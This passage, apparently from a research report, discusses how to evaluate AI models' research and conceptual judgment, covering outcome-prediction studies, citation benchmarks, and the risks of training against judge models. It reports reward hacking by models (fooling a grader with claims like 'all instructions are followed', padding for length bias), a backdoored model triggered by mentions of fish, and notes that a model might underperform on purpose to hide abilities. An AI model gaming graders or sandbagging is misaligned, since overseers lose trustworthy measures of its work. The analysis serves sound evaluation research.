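Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar effect of training with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, and their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. Unlike those of Wen and colleagues, their pairs can combine results from different papers, so some ideas may have won because of more data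 or computing power.

In both studies, the most accurate model gave its answer without reasoning. The version that Mule and colleagues trained to explain its answers got 71.35%, and when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, accuracy fell to about 48%. A model that picks winners without usable reasons can still save researchers time, but it doesn't help them much with conceptual questions, because they need the reasons to check the answer.

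### Newer models and the size of an effect

Models from late 2026 can make useful predictions of experiment results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or recognising dog breeds. Half of the requests were for changes that would improve the program's score, and half were for changes that would worsen it. Five models then predicted the score after each change, given the program, its original score and the proposed change.

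| Model | $R^2$ | Right direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Here $R^2$ is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so Opus 5.5's correlation was 0.7. The slope measures how large the predicted changes were relative to the actual ones. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so when the actual change was 2 units, it predicted about 1.2 on average. All five models underestimated large effects. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that someone who always ran the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70% of the gain they would get from always running the best available idea.

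The figures for direction may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because half the changes were meant to do harm and a reader can often tell which. Results also varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. More reasoning helped the three strongest models and did little for the other two. The team found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas, a common worry when the same model proposes and judges them.

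Results in the natural sciences look worse. *SciPredict* (2026) covers 405 prediction tasks from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. Some leading models did better than people, but those models were right only about 20% of the time and were no more accurate when they were confident. Their confidence therefore wouldn't help someone choosing experiments decide which predictions to trust.

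### Why conceptual questions have no such results

Tests like these avoid the main weakness of expert ratings, because an experiment can show that all the experts were wrong. But they can't replace ratings on conceptual questions, which have no accepted method for answering them. If an experiment could settle whether utilitarianism is true, the question would no longer count as conceptual.

Much AI safety research can be only partly evaluated without expert ratings. TASTE's proposal about attackers who notice side effects of a monitoring system would produce a clear result, since the extra information either helps the attacks or doesn't. Researchers could ask models to predict that result and then run the project. But they would still have to judge whether the test attacks resemble what a scheming AI would do, and whether the answer is worth several months of work. Most of TASTE's pairs compare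 projects on different questions, and there is no shared benchmark for ranking them.

Even a result that everyone accepts may be of little help in judging a project's value. A method can outperform others on three unimportant benchmarks, and researchers can learn more from a failed experiment than from a successful one.

### Citations

Some researchers use later citations as a sign of value, since other scientists have to find a paper worth mentioning. *TastyBench*, a 2025 research update, ranks 38 papers on training language models with reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. The team had a model reduce each abstract to its core idea, without the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the team turned their choices into a second ranking.

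Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, whether the team asked them which project to pursue or asked directly which paper had gathered citations faster. Longer summaries didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, it scored 0.525, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team concluded that these models didn't have superhuman research taste. It rightly did not claim that models are worse than people, since no people took the test.

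Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion with far more data. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They then trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. These are the percentages of correct answers for a model with 30 billion parameters:

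| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Peer-review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 78.1 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, 1.1 points below the trained model, a gap well within the noise. The results probably differ from those on *TastyBench* in large part because the papers differ. *TastyBench* compares papers on one narrow topic that all had at least 20 citations, while Tong and colleagues' pairs span whole fields and leave out close calls.

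One objection to using citations is that they measure attention. Papers also get cited because their topic is crowded, their authors are famous or they offer a handy tool. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model has to choose between a new optimisation algorithm and a way of producing training data. It correctly picks the algorithm, reasoning that optimisation methods stay relevant while data methods change quickly. This is a sensible way to guess what people will cite, but it doesn't involve judging whether either method is good.

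Tong and colleagues ruled out the simplest versions of the objection. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers had links to the same academic or covered very similar topics. The model also got better at predicting peer-review scores, which suggests it learned something besides popularity, since reviewers have to look at the work itself, though they may also like fashionable topics. But it got better at predicting online attention as well, as one would expect if it had partly learned what gets noticed.

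Citations would probably work even less well for conceptual research. Few people write about some conceptual questions, so a handful of citations can change a paper's rank. An argument that persuades everyone to abandon a line of research may get few citations because nobody still works in that area, and a provocative mistake may get many from people correcting it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers go largely unnoticed for years before becoming influential.

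### Predicting what researchers do next

Models can also be tested on how well they forecast what researchers will study. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date and compared up to five of each model's ideas with papers that appeared later. Across 624 such tests, two small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1. The Qwen2.5 models also made broader forecasts, which are easier to match, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the advantage came from this. Like a citation count, the score depends on what researchers chose to do, even if they chose poorly.

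A small experiment from 2026 applied a similar idea to single AI safety papers. The researchers hid everything in four papers except each paper's main finding, then asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments, with up to 64 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether a proposal matched a hidden experiment. To match, a proposal had to change the same thing in the same way, but it could predict the wrong result.

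The share of hidden claims recovered varied more between papers than between models. GPT-5.5 recovered about 9 of the 12 hidden claims in one paper but only about 1 of 7 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the newer and stronger Fable 5 on all four papers when both had 64 attempts.

The hardest paper was about models trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. These models behaved well in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden claims were about "inoculation prompting", in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. None of the models tested on this paper made the connection to inoculation prompting.

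The models being tested did propose other reasonable experiments, such as giving the trained model to someone who doesn't know about the fish and seeing whether they can find the trigger. The test gives no credit for that idea because the paper's experiment was different. This method avoids asking experts for ratings, but it treats one team's choices as the only right ones. A panel of raters could have recognised a good experiment that the team hadn't run. The papers also have to be newer than the models' training data, so researchers need new papers for each generation of models.

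## What happens when such a benchmark becomes the main target?

How far anyone can trust a score on LMCA or TASTE depends on how they use it. A rough measure is enough to track models' progress. A laboratory needs much better evidence before it hands safety research over to a model. Training a model to score well is riskier still, because the training can raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

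### Tracking, relying and training

The Conceptual Reasoning Index compares models over time, and researchers can also compare one model before and after a change. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to avoid risky gambles. Their reason was that a misaligned AI that prefers a modest, safe payment might accept a deal with humans instead of rebelling. They used LMCA to check whether the training had damaged the models' conceptual reasoning and report that this reasoning was largely unchanged.

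The training didn't target LMCA, so a large drop in scores would have been a clear warning. The lack of a drop is weaker evidence that reasoning was unharmed, because a model that gets some of its points from surface cues could become worse at reasoning and keep those points. Such checks are still worth running, since another test in the same study showed that all four models had become more inclined to prefer short-term rewards, which nobody had intended.

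Before relying on a model for safety research, a laboratory has to know how good the model's judgment is in absolute terms, and where it fails. Suppose two judge models score about the same, each getting 5 arguments in 100 wrong. The first makes scattered mistakes, while the second accepts five bad arguments that a new AI system is safe. The second is much more dangerous to rely on.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is a recent example of evidence for this kind of decision. It covers ten known alignment failures and compares automated researchers with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The results cover only problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and according to the paper, they may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A laboratory might be tempted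 to use an LMCA or TASTE score as evidence about that kind of research.

The LMCA project has already fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on expert judgments, which made it much better at predicting the experts' ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests that a natural next step is to use such a judge to train other models to write good arguments. The team writes, "We expect reward hacking to be a major challenge". Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainer didn't intend, and the team thinks there are probably many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better.

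### Goodhart's law in numbers

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A mild version of this happens even when nobody trains a model and a judge only picks the best of several texts.

Suppose a model writes 100 critiques of a position and a judge picks the one it rates highest. The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the critiques' true quality, and both are normally distributed. If $s$ is a critique's score and $q$ its quality, each in standard deviations from the average, then

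$$E[q\mid s]=0.7\,s$$

The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The chosen critique's quality is therefore only about 0.7 × 2.5 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations above average. Part of its high score comes from quality, and the rest from the judge's errors, which happened to favour it.

| Critiques to choose from | Score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
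| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

Choosing from more critiques keeps improving the winner's quality. But the gap between its score and its quality also grows, from about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, so anyone who trusted the score would overestimate the quality by more and more.

An LMCA score of 70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7 with the experts' ratings, which differs from the correlation with quality. If a perfect judge would score 85 and the model shares none of the raters' errors, the model's correlation with quality is 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82. If it shares some of their errors, the correlation is lower.

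### Why training can do worse than selection

The calculation above treats the judge's errors as random noise. Real judges also have habits, and a model can learn to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two in a simple equation:

$$J = q + B + \varepsilon$$

The judge's score $J$ is the text's quality $q$, plus the effect of the judge's biases $B$, plus noise $\varepsilon$. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of $q$.

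Length could become such a bias in a judge trained on LMCA, because the team's long critiques are almost always strong. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to its rating for every 100 words. A model writes a 200-word critique with a quality of 0.3, and the judge rates it 0.5. The model then learns to add 400 words of padding, which lowers the quality to 0.2 but raises the judge's rating to 0.8. Choosing the best of 100 ordinary drafts wouldn't do this much damage if none of them was close to 600 words long, but training can produce critiques that the model would never have written before and that are unlike any the judge was trained on.

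Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" model in place of humans. They trained smaller judge models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised another model's answers against a small judge and scored those answers with the gold model.

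They used two methods. One was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$), and the other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards answers that score well. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell. These formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

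Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the distance between the optimised answers and the original model's, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the judge. With best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance.

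Best-of-$n$ moves away from the original model very slowly. Keeping the best of 100 answers gives a distance of about 1.9, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-$n$. The danger is in training past that peak, when the gold score falls but the judge's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the judge's score will not notice. Gao and colleagues point out that random noise of the kind in the table can't explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to the judge failing on answers unlike those it learned from.

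Larger judges and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the judges hardly beat chance. That threshold no longer applies, since the Qwen judge learned a lot from a few hundred ratings. But a judge trained on so little data probably still has many weaknesses that strong optimisation could find.

Training directly on experts' preferences, without a judge, might not help. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier research found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

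### Reward hacking in 2026

Stronger judges help, but the problem still appears in recent experiments. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria for a good answer, and a grader model decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the grader's decisions but did not influence the training.

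The team ran the training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the original model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader on 92% of both. At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that the grader newly counted as met. The table shows how many of these criteria all three panel members rejected.

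| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, most of what the weak grader newly rewarded was wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

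Training against even the strong grader didn't guarantee better answers overall. Model judges with the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without the list preferred the original model's. The lists mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the trained model's answers became more complete, but they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

LMCA's rubric would avoid some of this, because it penalises errors and padding. But in about a third of their mistakes, the graders gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated. Models already write many vague critiques that only hint at an objection, and training against a judge that fills in the rest would lead them to write more of these. This is an inference from a different task, but the LMCA team could test it cheaply by having experts rate critiques from successive stages of a training run.

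Some hacks are easy to fix once someone notices them. During early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model in training began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader rewarded it for this. The team added two criteria to make the grader check for such tricks, which solved the problem in its experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a more general remedy: leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed target.

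Collecting fresh human judgments is another remedy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into $k$ rounds, with a new judge for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. For conceptual arguments, this would use up the scarcest resource, expert time. If each round needed 500 new ratings at 5 to 15 minutes each, it would take an expert roughly 40 to 125 hours.

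### When the raters are wrong

A model loses points whenever it correctly disagrees with the experts. If the score is only used to track progress, a few such cases add some error to the measurement. When a model is trained on the score, these cases also push it towards the experts' mistakes.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example of widespread expert error. Nineteenth-century physicists generally believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If a benchmark in 1880 had scored models on how well they matched leading physicists' ratings, a model would have lost points for giving a high rating to a good argument against the aether.

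The paper, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about automated alignment research in general and doesn't discuss LMCA. It mainly concerns tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so that people's approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Physicists could eventually correct their mistake by experiment, but safety researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover a mistake about a powerful AI system only after deploying it.

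LMCA's design partly addresses this worry, because a model rates arguments and can score well without sharing the raters' conclusions. The raters can also learn from the models. Emery Cooper reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest judge models and could have corrected a rating if a model's rating had revealed something she missed.

This protects dissent only when the disagreement is large and Cooper comes to see the point. She would be least likely to see it if the mistake were part of how people in her field usually think. Heavy training on a small group's ratings could also make models less willing to question widely accepted ideas, and Cooper and colleagues call such questioning "an essential philosophical skill".

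### Judgment better than the raters'

Safety researchers would most like help from models whose judgment is better than their own. A score based on the researchers' ratings can provide only limited evidence that a model's judgment is better than theirs.

A model can score higher on LMCA by making fewer slips than a single expert. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.72, a model that scores 80 matches one of them better than the other expert does. The model might be a better judge than either expert, or it might share the habits of the expert whose ratings it predicts.

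Scores above the ceiling of roughly 85 would be a bad sign, because a model could reach them only by reproducing some of the raters' errors. Once a model is near the ceiling, a developer who keeps training for a higher score is mostly training it to imitate the raters. Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is, so the developer might not notice when this starts.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because aligning a very capable AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. They suggest studying it with tasks that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts to check. Researchers could adapt this to LMCA by having students rate critiques, training a judge on those ratings, and comparing both sets of ratings with the experts'. If the judge's ratings were closer to the experts' than the students' were, that would be some evidence that a judge can learn more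 than its raters know. It wouldn't prove that the same happens when the raters are the best experts available.

### Errors that nobody sees

Training can reduce the number of mistakes in a model's work and still make the remaining ones harder to find. For example, a model might make 100 errors in a body of research, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training on the reviewers' feedback removes those 80, the work is much better, but the reviewers now find nothing wrong with it even though 20 errors remain. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising for human approval concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

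Adding reviewers helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose a model writes an argument that a system is safe, a second model checks it, and a researcher approves it. If the argument has a serious flaw, each of the three has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if they miss flaws independently, but 20% if they all miss the same flaws.

A judge trained on expert ratings is less likely to be an independent check. It learns from the same kind of people who will later review the research, and it may come from the same family as the model that wrote the research. The benchmark can't detect this problem because it counts a mistake shared by the judge and the raters as agreement.

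The other parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index provide a partial check. An expert's mistaken view of an argument doesn't change which probabilities are inconsistent or what a decision theory recommends. If training on LMCA raised a model's score on it by 20 points and left the other two scores unchanged, the model's index score would rise by 12, but the three separate scores would show that the gain was narrow. The best models already score too close to the ceiling on DTBench for it to help much, which leaves mainly ACCoRD.

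A model could also do badly on purpose to hide what it can do, in which case its score would underestimate its ability.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also sees evaluation as one of the main obstacles to automating alignment research. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He proposes automating that part first and using its results to help safely automate the remaining work, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". In the discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, he adds that human evaluation has a better track record in sciences such as biology and physics than in philosophy or futurism.

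Under this plan, a laboratory wouldn't have to trust LMCA scores early on, because people could check most of the AI's work in other ways. But even empirical research requires some conceptual judgments, such as whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to. Carlsmith's approach makes these judgments easier by giving researchers results to argue about, but researchers still have to make them.

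### The case for building them anyway

Critics and builders agree that we need better ways to measure AI agents on hard-to-supervise tasks. Bowkis and colleagues list this among the research they want to see, and Baig and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why TASTE is needed.

The builders' main argument is that developers can't deliberately improve an ability they can't measure. Without a benchmark, conceptual ability might improve as a side effect of other training, but nobody would know how far it lagged behind dangerous capabilities or whether a new training method had helped. Even a flawed test could detect a large change in that gap or a large effect from a new method.

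The strength of this argument depends on whether conceptual ability would develop soon enough on its own. Carlsmith accepts that companies will face market pressure to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science requires it. If that pressure is enough, a benchmark is useful mainly for tracking progress. If it isn't, developers will want to train on expert judgments, the use these benchmarks support least well.

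Cooper and colleagues also expect LMCA to begin saturating around August 2027. Saturation could come sooner if companies start training heavily on expert ratings. The team plans to retire saturated tests, add new ones and perhaps change the weights. Replacing tests makes the index harder to game, since a developer who has trained for one test gains less from the next. It also makes scores from different years harder to compare, unless the team runs older models on the new tests.

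### Restricted access

Both teams limit who can get their data. The LMCA team initially offered to share about 500 of its more than 1,000 rated critiques. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, it would usually consider requests only from people or organisations it knew, or whose work it could assess very easily, because it didn't have the capacity to evaluate other applicants properly. Researchers still have to request access to LMCA, and TASTE is available on request to AI safety researchers.

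Restricting access makes the ratings less likely to end up in a model's training data by accident. Some of the material can still get in, because the LMCA paper contains the rubric and a few rated examples, and many of the positions come from published books and websites. Early on, sharing only half the critiques also meant that the other half could serve as a test that no outsider had trained on, although the team didn't give this as its reason.

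The drawback is that fewer people can look for mistakes. An academic philosopher with no links to AI safety may be the most likely to notice a convention that all the raters take for granted, but would have had trouble meeting the team's early conditions. Anthropic staff also helped create both benchmarks, and Anthropic's models had the highest scores on both in August 2026. This makes independent checks more valuable, though it needn't mean that anything is wrong. Dhoot and colleagues' study shows that outside researchers can obtain and use LMCA, but auditing its ratings would require experts to rate the critiques afresh.

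The benchmarks' builders have published some of the most specific criticism, such as warnings about LMCA's surface cues and TASTE's small size. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a random sample of the items with the raters' comments, keep the rest private, and let a few outside experts rate some of the private items.

### Keeping one test out of training

Developers who train on one set of judgments can test the result on another. Baig and colleagues say that TASTE's most immediate use is as a held-out evaluation of methods for improving models' research judgment. A developer could train a model on LMCA's ratings, then use TASTE to check whether it also got better at choosing between research proposals. TASTE's tasks and most of its raters are different from LMCA's, so imitation of Cooper could not easily explain a clear improvement.

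With only 92 pairs, a gain in accuracy of less than about 15 points could easily be luck. That threshold is two standard errors, assuming the model's errors before and after training are independent.

Repeated use would also make TASTE scores less reliable. Suppose a developer tries 20 training methods, none of which works, and keeps the one with the highest TASTE score. If each trained model guesses independently, the best of them will get about 60% of the pairs right, the same as Claude Fable 5. This selection makes TASTE part of the training process, even though no model trained on its answers. The developer would need new pairs to find out whether the chosen method works.
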